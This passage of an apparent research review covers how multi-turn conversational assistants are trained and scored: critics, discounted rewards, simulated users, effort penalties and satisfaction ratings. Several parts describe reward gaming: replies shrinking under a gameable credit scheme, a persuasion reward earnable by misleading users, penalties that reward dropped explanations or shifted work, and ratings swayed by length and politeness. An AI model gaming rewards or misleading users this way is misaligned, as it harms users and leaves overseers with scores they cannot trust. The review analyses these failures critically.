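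To improve on this, the researchers collected 15,000 conversations and paired those on the same task that ended with different scores. They used these pairs to train a critic, a second model that rates each reply. Unlike the assistant, the critic can read the reference solution. For each turn, the researchers sampled 16 replies and used DPO to train the assistant to favour the half the critic rated higher. This brought the success rate to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o's. DPO on whole conversations, with no critic, reached 34.4%. Training the assistant to imitate successful conversations reached only 28.2%, and the researchers noted that it often memorized solutions to the training tasks.

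Success was only 31.2% when the critic had no access to the reference. The critic also averages its score over the words in a reply. When the researchers removed the averaging, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter, and it completed only 3.6% of tasks, although the ten unit tests were the same. The method that divides the final check's credit among the replies may therefore be easy to game even when the check itself is hard to game.

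Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea more widely in *UserRL*. They built eight environments, including planning a trip around a user's tastes, guessing what the user is thinking of and handling customer service. A language model plays the user, but fixed rules measure the assistant's progress. When they gave each turn only the reward it had earned itself, training collapsed, because a clarifying question earns nothing when the assistant asks it. Giving every turn the same credit worked better.

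They also compared two ways of scoring the whole conversation. One adds up the rewards *r_j* from each turn *j*, and the other counts later rewards for less:

$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1}r_j$$

With γ at 0.9, for example, an assistant that solves the problem on the third turn earns 0.81, and one that solves it on the tenth earns 0.39. Both would earn 1 from the plain sum. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the eight environments when trained on the discounted score, compared with 0.508 when trained on the plain sum. The discount improved task results as well as speed, and it did the same for a smaller model.

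### Requests with no answer key

All of these checks need someone to know the right result before the conversation starts. Zhou and colleagues admit that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of what they want, but they think it is reasonable to assume a clear reference because it makes the scoring more reliable. People often come to an assistant because they don't have the answer. Someone who asks how to break bad news to a friend, or whether to change careers, has no reference text to compare the advice with, and no program can test whether the advice works.

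One response is to train only on checkable tasks and hope that the skills carry over. They partly did for CollabLLM, whose coding-trained model asked more questions about ambiguous stories. Another response is to broaden the definition of success to include tasks without checkable answers. Laban and colleagues, for example, used an LLM judge to grade summaries, which brings back some of the weaknesses of ratings.

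UserRL's persuasion environment uses a more troubling substitute. The assistant argues for a claim, and the environment measures success by how far the simulated user's attitude changes. There is no answer to verify, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true or whether the user benefits from changing their mind. An assistant could earn this reward by misleading the user, yet the score would appear beside ordinary task scores in a table of results.

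### Goals that change

A fixed answer also assumes that the user's goal stays the same. Suppose a simulated user starts out wanting a weekend in Rome, learns the price and decides on Naples. If the answer key still has Rome, an assistant that accepts the change will fail and one that talks the user back into Rome will pass. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' tests reveal their requirements gradually but never revise them. According to The Decoder, Laban suspects that people who change their minds partway through would cause larger losses than those in the tests.

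Developers could write changes of mind into the script and update the answer key to match, but they would have to anticipate each change. Real people also change their goals because of something the assistant tells them, and no script can cover all of those changes. A reward based on the original goal would then penalize the assistant for giving useful information.

### A simulated user who knows the answer

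A simulated user usually has access to the full solution so that it can answer questions consistently. In UserRL, it holds the true answer and reveals it only when the assistant asks. In ColBench's web-page task, it compares the assistant's page with the reference page and describes the differences, so an assistant can succeed by sending rough drafts and making the corrections. In the coding task, the simulated user may not write code, which limits leaks, but a detailed enough description of a function gives away almost as much as the code. Some of the gain from 6.9% to 22.4% may therefore come from the simulated user knowing far more than most people who ask for code.

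Real people can reveal a lot too. Qian and colleagues had people replace the simulated user in two environments. In the guessing game, their 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. GPT-4o, playing the user, had mostly answered with a word such as "yes" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. The higher score is encouraging for the trained model, but it also shows that the score depends heavily on who plays the user.

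Later, larger tests found the same dependence on the simulated user. *MIMESIS* evaluated an assistant trained with UserRL's method against several simulated users. In one environment used in its training, the assistant scored 45.2 when GPT-5.6 played the user and 8.7 when Kimi K3 did. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has language models play travellers who may not mention everything they need. One character, a concise planner, mentioned only 8.6% of its needs on average when GPT-6 Luna played it. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the same character in conversation with Claude Opus 5.5, it mentioned 67.1%, and the assistant's reward was 14.8 points lower. A developer who trains on success with one simulated user may therefore be partly training the assistant to suit the way that user reveals its needs.

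### What happens when only success counts

Even a perfect check of whether the task was completed leaves out much of what the user gets from a conversation. It gives the same reward whether a good result took two minutes or an hour, and a tutor can earn that reward by handing over the answer. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured part of what such a check misses by training the same model with and without rewards for how it treated the user.

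Their training environment, UserVille, takes tasks with checkable answers and makes the requests vague. In the software tasks, a language model shortened requests from an average of 194 words to 11. One research question described an author by his studies, his work in Nepal and the United States, and the funding of a paper he wrote with eight others. The vague version was "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?" The simulated user keeps the full version and uses it to answer the assistant's questions.

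Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about how the assistant should ask. Some want a single short question, some want multiple choice, and some don't want any questions. The researchers used 12 preferences in training and kept 8 for testing, including questions in Italian, questions without commas and questions that contain a joke. The reward for a conversation, in the method they call PPP, is

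$$R=R_{\mathrm{Prod}}+R_{\mathrm{Proact}}+R_{\mathrm{Pers}}$$

*R*_Prod, for productivity, is the task score. In the research task, it depends on whether the final answer is correct. In the software task, the assistant has to name the functions that need changing, and the score (F1) combines the share of named functions that are correct with the share of correct functions it named.

*R*_Proact, the proactivity reward, depends on how hard the questions are to answer. A question is low-effort if the full request already contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user has to think about it and then say they don't know, and high-effort if answering would mean extra work such as reading the code. A conversation earns 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

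*R*_Pers, for personalization, adds 0.05 if the assistant follows the user's preference and subtracts a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty is 0.1 for an overlong question to a user who likes short ones, 0.5 for an open question to a user who wants multiple choice, and 1 for any question to a user who wants none. Simple rules check 6 of the preferences, and an LLM judge checks the other 14.

Suppose the assistant scores 0.8 on the software task after asking one low-effort question and one medium-effort question. One of them is too long for a user who likes short questions, so the reward is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. The method limits this total to between 0 and 1 before comparing conversations. A perfect result therefore can't gain anything from the two bonuses, and a failed task with no bonus can't lose anything from bad questions. Most of the incentive to ask good questions comes from conversations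 in which the assistant succeeds at the task but annoys the user with its questions.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, separately on this reward and on productivity alone. Each score in the table runs from 0 to 100. Proactivity is the share of conversations that required little effort from the user. Personalization is the share that followed the preference, among conversations with at least one question.

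| Model | Software: productivity | Proactivity | Personalization | Research: productivity | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Productivity only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| All three terms | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 |

Training on productivity alone raised the task score by 18.2 points in software and 7.3 in research. Personalization fell by 11.6 and 16.6 points, as the model stopped following preferences that it had mostly followed before. Sun and colleagues conclude that training only for the task harms the quality of interaction. Their final scores support this for personalization but not for proactivity, which hardly changed, falling by 1.3 points in one task and rising by 2.0 in the other.

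Adding the other two terms barely changed task performance. The model trained on all three scored half a point lower than the success-only model in software and about a point higher in research, so sacrificing the user's preferences had not led to better results. The researchers also tried the full software task, which requires repairing the code and passing unit tests. With vague requests, training on all three terms raised the repair rate from 29% to about 36%. With precise requests, where there was little to ask about, the rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

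The same rules defined a good question in training and testing, so some of the improvement in the table shows only that the model learned those rules. In a separate test that didn't rely on them, 33 people with programming experience worked with three assistants on 100 software problems, without knowing which model they had. The assistant trained on all three terms resolved 71% of the problems and its untrained version resolved 70%, but people gave the trained one a higher overall score, 3.75 against 3.45. GPT-5 resolved 85% of the problems, but its score of 3.79 was only slightly higher than the trained assistant's.

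Participants clearly valued more than success, although their ratings can't show whether the conversations they preferred helped them more. In 79% of cases, they said the trained assistant asked roughly the right number of questions. But it asked more high-effort questions than the other two assistants did, and some people complained that its questions were generic or repetitive. Participants could also see the full problem description and the correct fix, so answering was probably easier for them than for someone who had only noticed that the software was broken.

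## Should the reward count the user's effort?

A check on the result doesn't measure how much work the user did to get it, so a reward meant to save the user effort has to count that work too.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares talking in person with telephone calls, letters and typed messages, and describes eleven "costs" of communicating. The speaker has to work out what to say and then say it. The listener has to take it in and understand it. Both have to deal with delays and mistakes, and with *repairs*, the linguists' word for clearing up misunderstandings. People trade these costs against each other. A letter writer can plan each sentence, but a long silence on the telephone is awkward, so callers speak sooner and correct themselves as they go.

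A program can count only part of this.

| Measure | What it stands for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Waiting and switching attention | Whether the user had to answer yes or no, or read a page of code |
| Tokens the user writes | Composing and typing a message | The thinking behind a short reply |
| Tokens the user reads | Taking in the assistant's text | Skimming, and checking whether the text is right |
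| Time | All of the user's attention, including checking | Breaks and other work done meanwhile |
| Corrections and rephrasings | Repairing misunderstandings | Mistakes the user never noticed |

A simulated user's speed has nothing to do with a person's, so training rewards usually rely on turns and tokens.

### Least collaborative effort

It isn't obvious whose effort a good conversation should save. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed the *principle of least collaborative effort*, that people in a conversation try to minimize their joint effort. In one of their recorded conversations, a speaker describes an abstract figure as a man reading with his book held to the left, the partner asks if he is standing up, and the speaker says yes. Starting with a rough description and checking it together took the pair less work than if the speaker had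 planned a perfect one. Clark and Brennan use the principle to explain why speakers prefer to correct their own mistakes, since a correction by the other person usually takes extra turns.

*Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Davies, 2006) tested the claim that conversation partners minimize their total effort, using recordings of pairs who had to reproduce a route on a map. The recordings gave more support to the principle that speakers save their own effort, sometimes at the expense of the task. Davies also points out that the first claim was hard to test because nobody had a concrete way to measure a pair's total effort.

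The guides in the map recordings face a choice that every assistant faces. A guide can ask whether the partner's map shows a burnt cottage before saying to go left past it, or can give the direction without asking. Asking adds a few words every time, while not asking adds work only when the partner's map has no cottage and the pair has to sort out the confusion.

*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) notes that neural networks spend no more effort on longer messages and that ordinary training doesn't penalize length. The effort that matters in a conversation with an assistant is therefore almost entirely the user's, and the assistant has no incentive to reduce it unless the reward provides one. The review also warns against pushing too hard for less effort, because in experiments where networks develop their own language, this pressure can make communication fail.

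### The same quality at 70 times the cost

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured how much interaction cost varies between conversations that end equally well. They define the cost of a session as

$$C=\text{user tokens}+0.5\times\text{assistant tokens}$$

The assistant's tokens count for half because people read faster than they write. A user who writes 200 tokens and reads 1,000 has a cost of 700. The productivity of a session is then

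$$P=z(Q)-z(C)$$

where *Q* is the quality of the finished work and *z* converts a value into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that task. A session one standard deviation above average in quality and half a standard deviation above average in cost has a productivity of 0.5. The idea of weighing success against cost comes from PARADISE, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems.

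The researchers applied these formulas to 184 finished sessions in which people worked with an assistant to plan a trip, analyse a table, or write the related-work section of a research paper. They added 42 sessions in which students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large collection of chats and present the result as a chart. An LLM judge scored each finished product from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers also scored some of the work, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.68 for the first three tasks and 0.74 for the charts.

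Among the sessions that produced travel plans in the top quality group, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70.6-fold difference. That ratio depends on the two most extreme sessions, but the researchers found that sessions with the same score often differed by a factor of ten or more in the other tasks too. A five-point scale can't separate a good plan from an excellent one, so some of the sessions that used more tokens may have produced better plans than their scores show. That seems unlikely to explain a 70-fold difference.

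Longer conversations went with better work in some tasks and worse work in others. The correlation between user effort and quality was +0.55 for related-work sections and +0.27 for travel plans, but −0.13 for table analysis and −0.48 for charts. Someone writing about earlier research may keep finding papers to add, while a student still talking to the assistant about a chart after an hour is probably stuck. These correlations don't show that more conversation would have improved a related-work section, or that stopping earlier would have improved a chart. Still, they make a single penalty for length look unwise, and Imai and colleagues warn that it would underrate assistants on tasks where longer conversations are productive.

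Asking users for a rating doesn't reliably measure their effort. If people noticed the effort and minded it, then among sessions of equal quality, those that took more effort should get lower ratings. Of six ratings, only satisfaction in the first three tasks reliably followed this pattern (a correlation of −0.24 with effort after adjusting for quality). In the chart task, students' confidence in their result rose with effort (+0.41), perhaps because they felt they had put more into it. Training on that confidence rating would unintentionally reward longer conversations.

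The productivity formula could reward below-average work if it were used in training, because it gives a standard deviation of effort the same weight as a standard deviation of quality, so a short enough session can still score as productive. Imai and colleagues propose the formula for comparing sessions, where a reader can see quality and effort separately, but training would use only the combined score.

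### Training with a small effort penalty

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant with a much smaller penalty, then removed the penalty to measure its effect. Their method, CToM, also teaches the assistant to predict what the user will say. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, show a draft, or submit the last draft it showed. Before showing a draft, it writes the reply it expects from the user. If that reply contains a complaint, the assistant revises the draft up to three times, and the user sees only the last version. During training, the simulated user also replies to the hidden drafts, and the assistant learns to predict those replies.

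The interaction cost of a conversation is

$$C=0.5\,\frac{n}{N}+0.1\min\Big(1,\frac{\ell_u}{B_u}\Big)+0.4\min\Big(1,\frac{\ell_a}{B_a}\Big)$$

Here *n* is the number of messages the user sends and *N* is the maximum number of turns, which was 4 for maths and 6 for coding and writing. ℓ_u and ℓ_a are the numbers of tokens the user writes and reads, and *B_u* and *B_a* are token budgets, which were 2,000 and 600 for coding. The reward is the task score, from 0 to 1, minus 0.01 times this cost.

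For example, a user in a coding conversation might send three messages, write 200 tokens and read 300. The user's effort comes to 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.46, so the penalty is 0.0046. Passing one more unit test out of ten would add 0.1 to the reward. Even the largest possible penalty is 0.01, a hundredth of the cap on CollabLLM's token penalty.

A penalty this small can still have a large effect because GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation within each group of conversations. Zeng and colleagues ran four conversations from each request. Suppose all four solve a maths problem, with user-effort scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their rewards differ by only a few thousandths, but after the division their advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. If one conversation succeeded and three failed, the success would get an advantage of about 1.5. So when the task scores are tied,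 the update pushes almost as hard towards a conversation that takes less effort from the user as it otherwise would towards a correct answer. This also happens when all four conversations fail, so the assistant learns to make failed conversations shorter.

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B and used a larger model from the same family to simulate the user. They trained four versions of CToM, with and without the penalty, and with and without learning to predict replies. They also trained the model using ordinary GRPO with the penalty but without the drafting and prediction steps. The scores below are the percentage of maths problems solved, the percentage of unit tests passed, and the overlap (ROUGE-L) between the document and a reference, each with its standard error. Token counts are the number of tokens the user read in a whole conversation.

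| Training | Maths | Tokens | Coding | Tokens | Writing | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score only | 77.2 ± 1.8 | 581 | 48.1 ± 3.2 | 550 | 18.1 ± 0.4 | 1,168 |
| With penalty | 77.8 ± 1.8 | 290 | 47.0 ± 3.1 | 571 | 18.0 ± 0.4 | 1,198 |
| With prediction | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 871 | 54.4 ± 3.2 | 527 | 19.2 ± 0.4 | 1,396 |
| With both (CToM) | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 541 | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 460 | 19.1 ± 0.5 | 960 |
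| Ordinary GRPO with penalty | 74.1 ± 1.7 | 2,255 | 48.9 ± 3.2 | 253 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 353 |

Removing the penalty from CToM raised the score by 2.5 points in maths, 3.4 in coding and 0.1 in writing, but the user had to read 15 to 61% more, and every writing conversation ran to the six-turn limit. The increase in reading is much clearer than the gains in score, which could easily be noise. The standard error of the difference between the two versions' average scores, assuming they are independent, is roughly 2.3 points in maths and 4.4 in coding, so neither gain is much larger than one standard error. The penalty may have no effect on the score, or it may lower it by several points. The researchers trained each version once, so the standard errors don't include the variation between training runs.

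Learning to predict replies had a more convincing effect on the scores. Compared with training on the task score only, adding only prediction raised scores by 5.0 points in maths and 1.1 in writing, both about twice the standard error of the difference. Coding scores rose by 6.3 points, but that gain is less certain.

The penalty alone changed the score by no more than one standard error in all three tasks. It halved the amount of reading in maths but slightly increased it in coding and writing. Ties in the score may explain part of this difference. A maths answer is either right or wrong, so several conversations often get the same score, while in writing two documents rarely have exactly the same overlap with the reference. Ties can't explain all of it, because the penalty also shortened the writing conversations once the assistant had learned to predict replies.

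Zeng and colleagues report that users also sent fewer replies with CToM. After the opening request, users sent an average of 2.57 replies in coding, compared with 3.29 for the version trained only on the task score, and 3.89 in writing, compared with 4.79. Their maths comparison leaves out conversations that ended after the assistant's first message. If we include them, maths users sent an average of about 0.78 replies with CToM and 0.73 with the task-only version, so CToM no longer has an advantage in maths.

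In coding and writing, conversations with the ordinary GRPO model ended after the first program or draft, without using the user's feedback. Zeng and colleagues call this collapsed interaction and leave it out of their comparison of user effort. The penalty can't be the only cause, because the untrained model also stopped after its first draft. They did not train an ordinary version without the penalty, so we can't tell how much it contributed. A user might still reasonably prefer the collapsed version. In writing, CToM scored 1.2 points higher on overlap with the reference, but it took almost four more rounds and gave the user about 600 more tokens to read. In coding, it scored 2.1 points higher, which is well within the error. Whether the gain is worth the user's time depends on the user and on what the document is for, but the penalty's weight of 0.01 is the same in every case.

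No people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call a study with human users the most important next step. A real person's next reply is probably harder to predict than a reply from a language model following instructions.

### When does a question pay for itself?

In the breakfast example, M R and colleagues' formula for the value of a question left out the user's effort in answering. Both cost formulas can include that effort. Suppose an assistant isn't sure what a short program should do. It can ask a 20-token question, which the user answers in 10 tokens, or it can write a 150-token program and, if it guessed wrong, receive a 30-token correction and write the program again.

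With Imai and colleagues' weights, asking the question adds 10 + 10 = 20 to the user's effort. A wrong guess adds 105, with 75 for reading the extra program and 30 for the correction. Asking therefore saves effort if the guess would be wrong more than 19% of the time. If the assistant were writing a 600-token document instead, a wrong guess would add 330, and the threshold would fall to 6%.

With CToM's weights for coding, asking the same question about the program saves effort only if the guess would be wrong more than 53% of the time. The difference comes from the penalty on turns, which counts one more user message as much as 125 tokens of reading. If one correction is enough, a reward that counted only turns would never favour asking, because asking first always takes two rounds, while guessing takes two only when the guess is wrong. So the choice of unit largely decides whether training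 produces an assistant that asks.

The calculation assumes that the user notices a wrong guess. When they don't, the mistake stays in the result, so asking the user first is worth more than the effort it saves.

Imai and colleagues studied sessions with real people and compared the 59 most productive with the 59 least productive. In the productive sessions, 44% of the assistant's turns contained a probing question, compared with 27% in the others, and the questions tended to come earlier. Users in the unproductive sessions corrected misunderstandings 0.83 times on average, compared with 0.22 in the productive ones. They also sent twice as many follow-up messages. The researchers conclude that asking early saves the user from having to sort things out later.

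Part of this result comes from the definition of productivity, which includes cost, so the most productive sessions are bound to be short. The assistant asked an average of 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups, and the rate per turn was higher in the productive group only because those sessions had about half as many turns. The difference in repairs is more persuasive because it holds per turn. Users corrected misunderstandings in 8% of turns in unproductive sessions and 4% in productive ones. A higher rate of questions went with higher productivity for related-work sections (a correlation of 0.35) and travel plans (0.24), but not for tables or charts. The study did not assign assistants to ask or not to ask, so clearer requests may have both prompted good questions and made the work go smoothly.

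Zeng and colleagues did intervene, adding a training bonus that kept the assistant's choice between asking, drafting and submitting more varied, which made it ask more often. In maths, questions went from none to 22% of its actions, and its score fell by 7 points, almost three times the standard error of the difference. This is unsurprising, since the maths problems were complete and there was nothing useful to ask. In coding, the share of questions rose from 3% to 21% and the score fell by 2.1 points. In writing, the share rose from 33% to 46% and the score fell by 0.3 points. Both of these drops are well within the error. The bonus rewarded variety regardless of whether the questions were good, so the experiment shows only that asking more often isn't enough.

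These results fit with those of M R and colleagues, whose assistant benefited greatly from asking questions after training. Its user held details that it could learn only by asking. When a draft can draw out the same details, as it could in CToM's coding task, the assistant may learn to show a draft and let the user object. CToM's assistant asked a question in 27% of its coding actions when trained on the task score only, and in 3% when trained with prediction and the penalty. With prediction and the penalty, its score was slightly higher and the user sent fewer replies, but the user had to read a program before each reply, which is longer than a question.

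### What else the penalty can teach

A penalty on the user's effort rewards anything that reduces that effort, including changes that are bad for the user, such as skipping a necessary question or cutting the explanation. A check on the final answer won't detect a missing explanation. In CToM's maths runs without prediction, the penalty halved the text that users read and left the score unchanged. The missing text may have been padding, or it may have been working that a student needs to follow the solution. We can't tell which from the score, because it depends only on the final answer.

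The penalty can also move work onto the user. Telling someone to run the program and paste back the error takes the assistant a dozen tokens, but it may take the user ten minutes. If the user gives up and fixes the program by hand, the conversation still gets a small penalty. A reward that penalizes only the assistant's words would give it an incentive to save its own effort even when that makes more work for the user, as Davies found human speakers do with their partners. Counting both sides, as both formulas do, helps, but it misses any work that doesn't appear in the chat.

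Token counts don't measure the user's work in the chat well either. People in M R and colleagues' study read and wrote more words with the trained assistant but still finished sooner. A token count also ignores the order of questions, which matters as well as their number. Some questions depend on each other, as when a traveller can't choose a neighbourhood before choosing a city. If the assistant asks them all at once, the user has to work out which to answer first. *Prism* (2026) splits the request into smaller parts and asks about them in a logical order, and its developers report higher satisfaction and shorter completion times.

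The effort a user spends on checking is the hardest to see. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics professor who used several models to look for a proof. Most of the models' attempts contained subtle errors. One conjecture was useful, but the professor later thought that checking had taken so much time that working alone would have been faster. A short proof with a hidden mistake can take more of the user's time than a long, correct one.

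Imai and colleagues acknowledge that tokens don't capture mental load, attention, frustration or the work of checking an answer. To test whether their productivity rankings depended on the measure of effort, they tried counting only the user's tokens, only the assistant's, or only turns. The resulting rankings correlated with each other at 0.70 or higher in the first three tasks, and at 0.91 or higher for the charts. But the rankings agree partly because they all use the same quality scores, and even two unrelated measures of effort would produce rankings that correlate at about 0.5. Since all of the measures count what appears in the chat, their agreement also can't show that any of them tracks mental effort.

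### Effort worth spending

Shen and colleagues object to minimizing effort at all. In their view, a good assistant gives users more value the more effort they put in, and keeps them involved when a task needs it. One of their examples is a data scientist whose assistant delivers a finished report with hundreds of lines of code. The data scientist has done almost no work, but doesn't notice the wrong assumptions in the report or know what to ask next. Either of the cost formulas above might give this conversation a lower cost than one in which the assistant went through the data a step at a time, though reading the report would add to the cost.

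One simulation tested how extra effort affects the result by having GPT-4o play a traveller and plan a trip with assistants built on four different models. Each plan's score was the average share of common-sense and user requirements that it met. With every assistant, plans improved at first and levelled off after about five rounds. When the assistant was GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B, plans made with the user were no better than plans the assistant made alone, and in the logs these assistants tended to get stuck in loops.

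They also estimated how much the score would drop if users lost patience. Two versions of an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4 reached almost identical best scores, 0.680 and 0.681, but one took an extra step to decide whether to consult the user. If the user had quit after a set number of rounds without progress, the score would have been 21% lower with the simpler version and 35% lower with the one that took the extra step. Assistants with the same final quality can therefore require different amounts of patience, and a penalty based on total tokens may not reflect this.

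Plan quality also depended on the ratio of the assistant's tokens to the user's. Each model's plans were best within a certain range and got worse when either side did too much. The range was wider for the stronger model than for the weaker ones, so a penalty tuned on one model could push another out of its best range. Shen and colleagues tested only travel planning, with a simulated user, and describe counting rounds as a deliberate oversimplification of effort.

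Their measure suggests a fairer penalty that counts only rounds that don't improve the result. It would not penalize the useful rounds spent on a related-work section, but it would still penalize the hour a student spends stuck on a chart. However, it needs a score for every intermediate draft, and it would count even a good question as a wasted round until the next draft showed how much the answer helped, because Shen and colleagues carry the previous score forward when the assistant only asks something.

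## Do satisfaction ratings measure benefit?

Checking the result and counting the user's effort both leave out the user's opinion, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, either working through a maths problem or writing a document. They then rated each conversation from 1 to 10, and could also give each reply a thumbs up or down.

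Developers can also infer satisfaction from what users write. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to classify 238,636 reactions in the WildChat collection. It labelled 14.15% as criticism, 1.26% as praise and 84.59% as neutral. Gemini also rated every reply from 1 to 5, so most of those ratings are based on messages that express no opinion.

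The remaining ratings come from language models. A simulated user can rate a conversation it has just taken part in, and an LLM judge can rate a conversation from its transcript.

### What the rater knows

These raters differ in what they have to go on.

| Rater | Has access to | Usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Real user (thumbs, stars, a score) | Their own aims and how the conversation felt | Whether an unfamiliar answer is right |
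| Simulated user | A written goal, and often the correct answer | Anything about a real person that the instructions leave out |
| LLM judge with the transcript only | What both sides wrote | Aims the user never mentioned |
| LLM judge with the goal and the assistant's actions | Also what the user wanted and what the assistant did | How the conversation felt |
| Inference from messages | What users chose to write | What they kept to themselves |

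A developer who wants realistic ratings may limit the rater to what a user could notice, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* does with problems such as wrong formatting or a skipped instruction. A simulated user trained this way should overlook the same mistakes as a real one. Judges that see the user's goal, like those in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, can mark down a conversation that failed to meet that goal even if the user wouldn't have noticed. This makes the score more useful as a check, but no longer purely a measure of satisfaction.

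Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured how much it matters what a rater knows. Simulated customers asked assistants to change orders and flights in τ²-bench, where a program checks the result. Raters then scored the conversations from 1 to 7. A panel of three people read only the transcripts. So did a language model, which rated each conversation as if it were the customer. Another model was given the customer's goal and a record of the assistant's actions, and was told to put solving the problem and following company policy first.

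| Rater | Failures among conversations rated satisfactory | Failures among all conversations | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three people | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model with the conversation only | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Model with the goal and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers could not tell from the panel's high ratings whether the assistant had done the job. Only the model given the goal and the actions did clearly better than chance.

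The panel's result comes from 150 conversations, of which it rated 40 as satisfactory. Its members were onlookers rather than the customers. The sample included versions of the assistant that the researchers had deliberately impaired. One had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, yet the panel rated it 4.64 out of 7, higher than seven of the eight working versions. Its conversations broke off while they still seemed to be going well. The other three impaired versions scored between 2.69 and 3.12, below every working version. The panel noticed when an assistant was obviously broken, but couldn't tell whether one that sounded helpful had finished the task.

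Users rating their own conversations made similar mistakes. Of 31 maths sessions from SimulatorArena that users had rated 8 or higher out of 10, Bodhwani and colleagues found that 12 had ended in a wrong answer. The ratings could still be informative if lower-rated sessions ended in wrong answers more often.

Some of the apparent failures may be errors in the check. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in an earlier version of the same test. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the check, which accepts only one final state of the records and can't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure. But the customers couldn't inspect the records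 either, so some may have believed an assistant that had made the wrong change. Probably both kinds of error occurred, and the totals don't show how often. The same uncertainty applies to the panel's 57.5%, although the model with access to the assistant's actions agreed with the check much more often than the panel did.

### How closely do raters agree?

Researchers usually validate simulated ratings by comparing them with people's ratings. Dou and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For each task, they averaged ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type.

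When GPT-4o rated conversations that people had held, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.55, when a language model also played the user, because the rater then judged a different conversation from the one the person had held. Giving the simulated user a profile of a particular person, with details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. However, the researchers had extracted each profile from that person's real conversation, and a developer simulating new users would not have such a profile.

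Averages also hide how much individuals differ. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of people who had written about the same topic with the same assistant. In 41.9% of these pairs, the ratings differed by more than one point. Among the 34 maths pairs, 55.9% differed by that much, and in about a third, one person reached the right answer while the other didn't. A simulated rating can therefore match people's average opinion of an assistant and still be a poor guide to individual conversations, which a conversation-level reward has to score.

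Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar limit for their better-informed judge. Its average scores ranked 25 assistants in almost the same order as the check did (a correlation of 0.94). But the judge preferred the worse of two assistants 31% of the time when their success rates were nearly equal, and less than 1% of the time when the rates were further apart. Training also relies on close comparisons, because it compares several conversations held by the same assistant.

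*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* tries to improve on prompted simulators by training simulators on real conversations and Gemini's ratings of them. On conversations held back from training, the largest trained simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's, compared with 0.42 for a prompted model of the same size. Gemini scored highest, at 0.49, but its own ratings were the standard. The trained simulators' ratings were also closer to real people's.

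Agreement between two raters shows that one can replace the other, but not that their ratings measure benefit. In the GAUGE study, two language models' ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.83 and 0.85, about as closely as the panel's members agreed with each other. A developer who checked only this agreement would have approved the models as raters, although the panel's ratings had no useful relation to whether the task succeeded.

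### Length, politeness and agreement

Language models tend to give higher ratings than people do. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the same survey as the people who had talked to the assistant. It rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and gave higher scores for willingness to use the assistant again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

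Generous scores also make it hard to tell assistants apart. When Dou and colleagues tested 18 assistants with simulated users, 17 of them received interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 on document writing. In maths, the ratings varied more but didn't always match how often the simulated students got the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 8.36 and led students to the right answer 48% of the time, while Mistral Large 2 was rated 8.08 and did so 64% of the time.

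Longer replies can get higher scores for the wrong reason, as *SWEET-RL* found when length and formatting distracted its LLM judge. Politeness has a similar effect. The GAUGE panel rated each conversation on respect, clarity, helpfulness, satisfaction and whether they would come back. These scores were so closely correlated that Bodhwani and colleagues describe them as roughly a single impression that the conversation felt good. Of the conversations rated highly for respect, 63.6% had failed.

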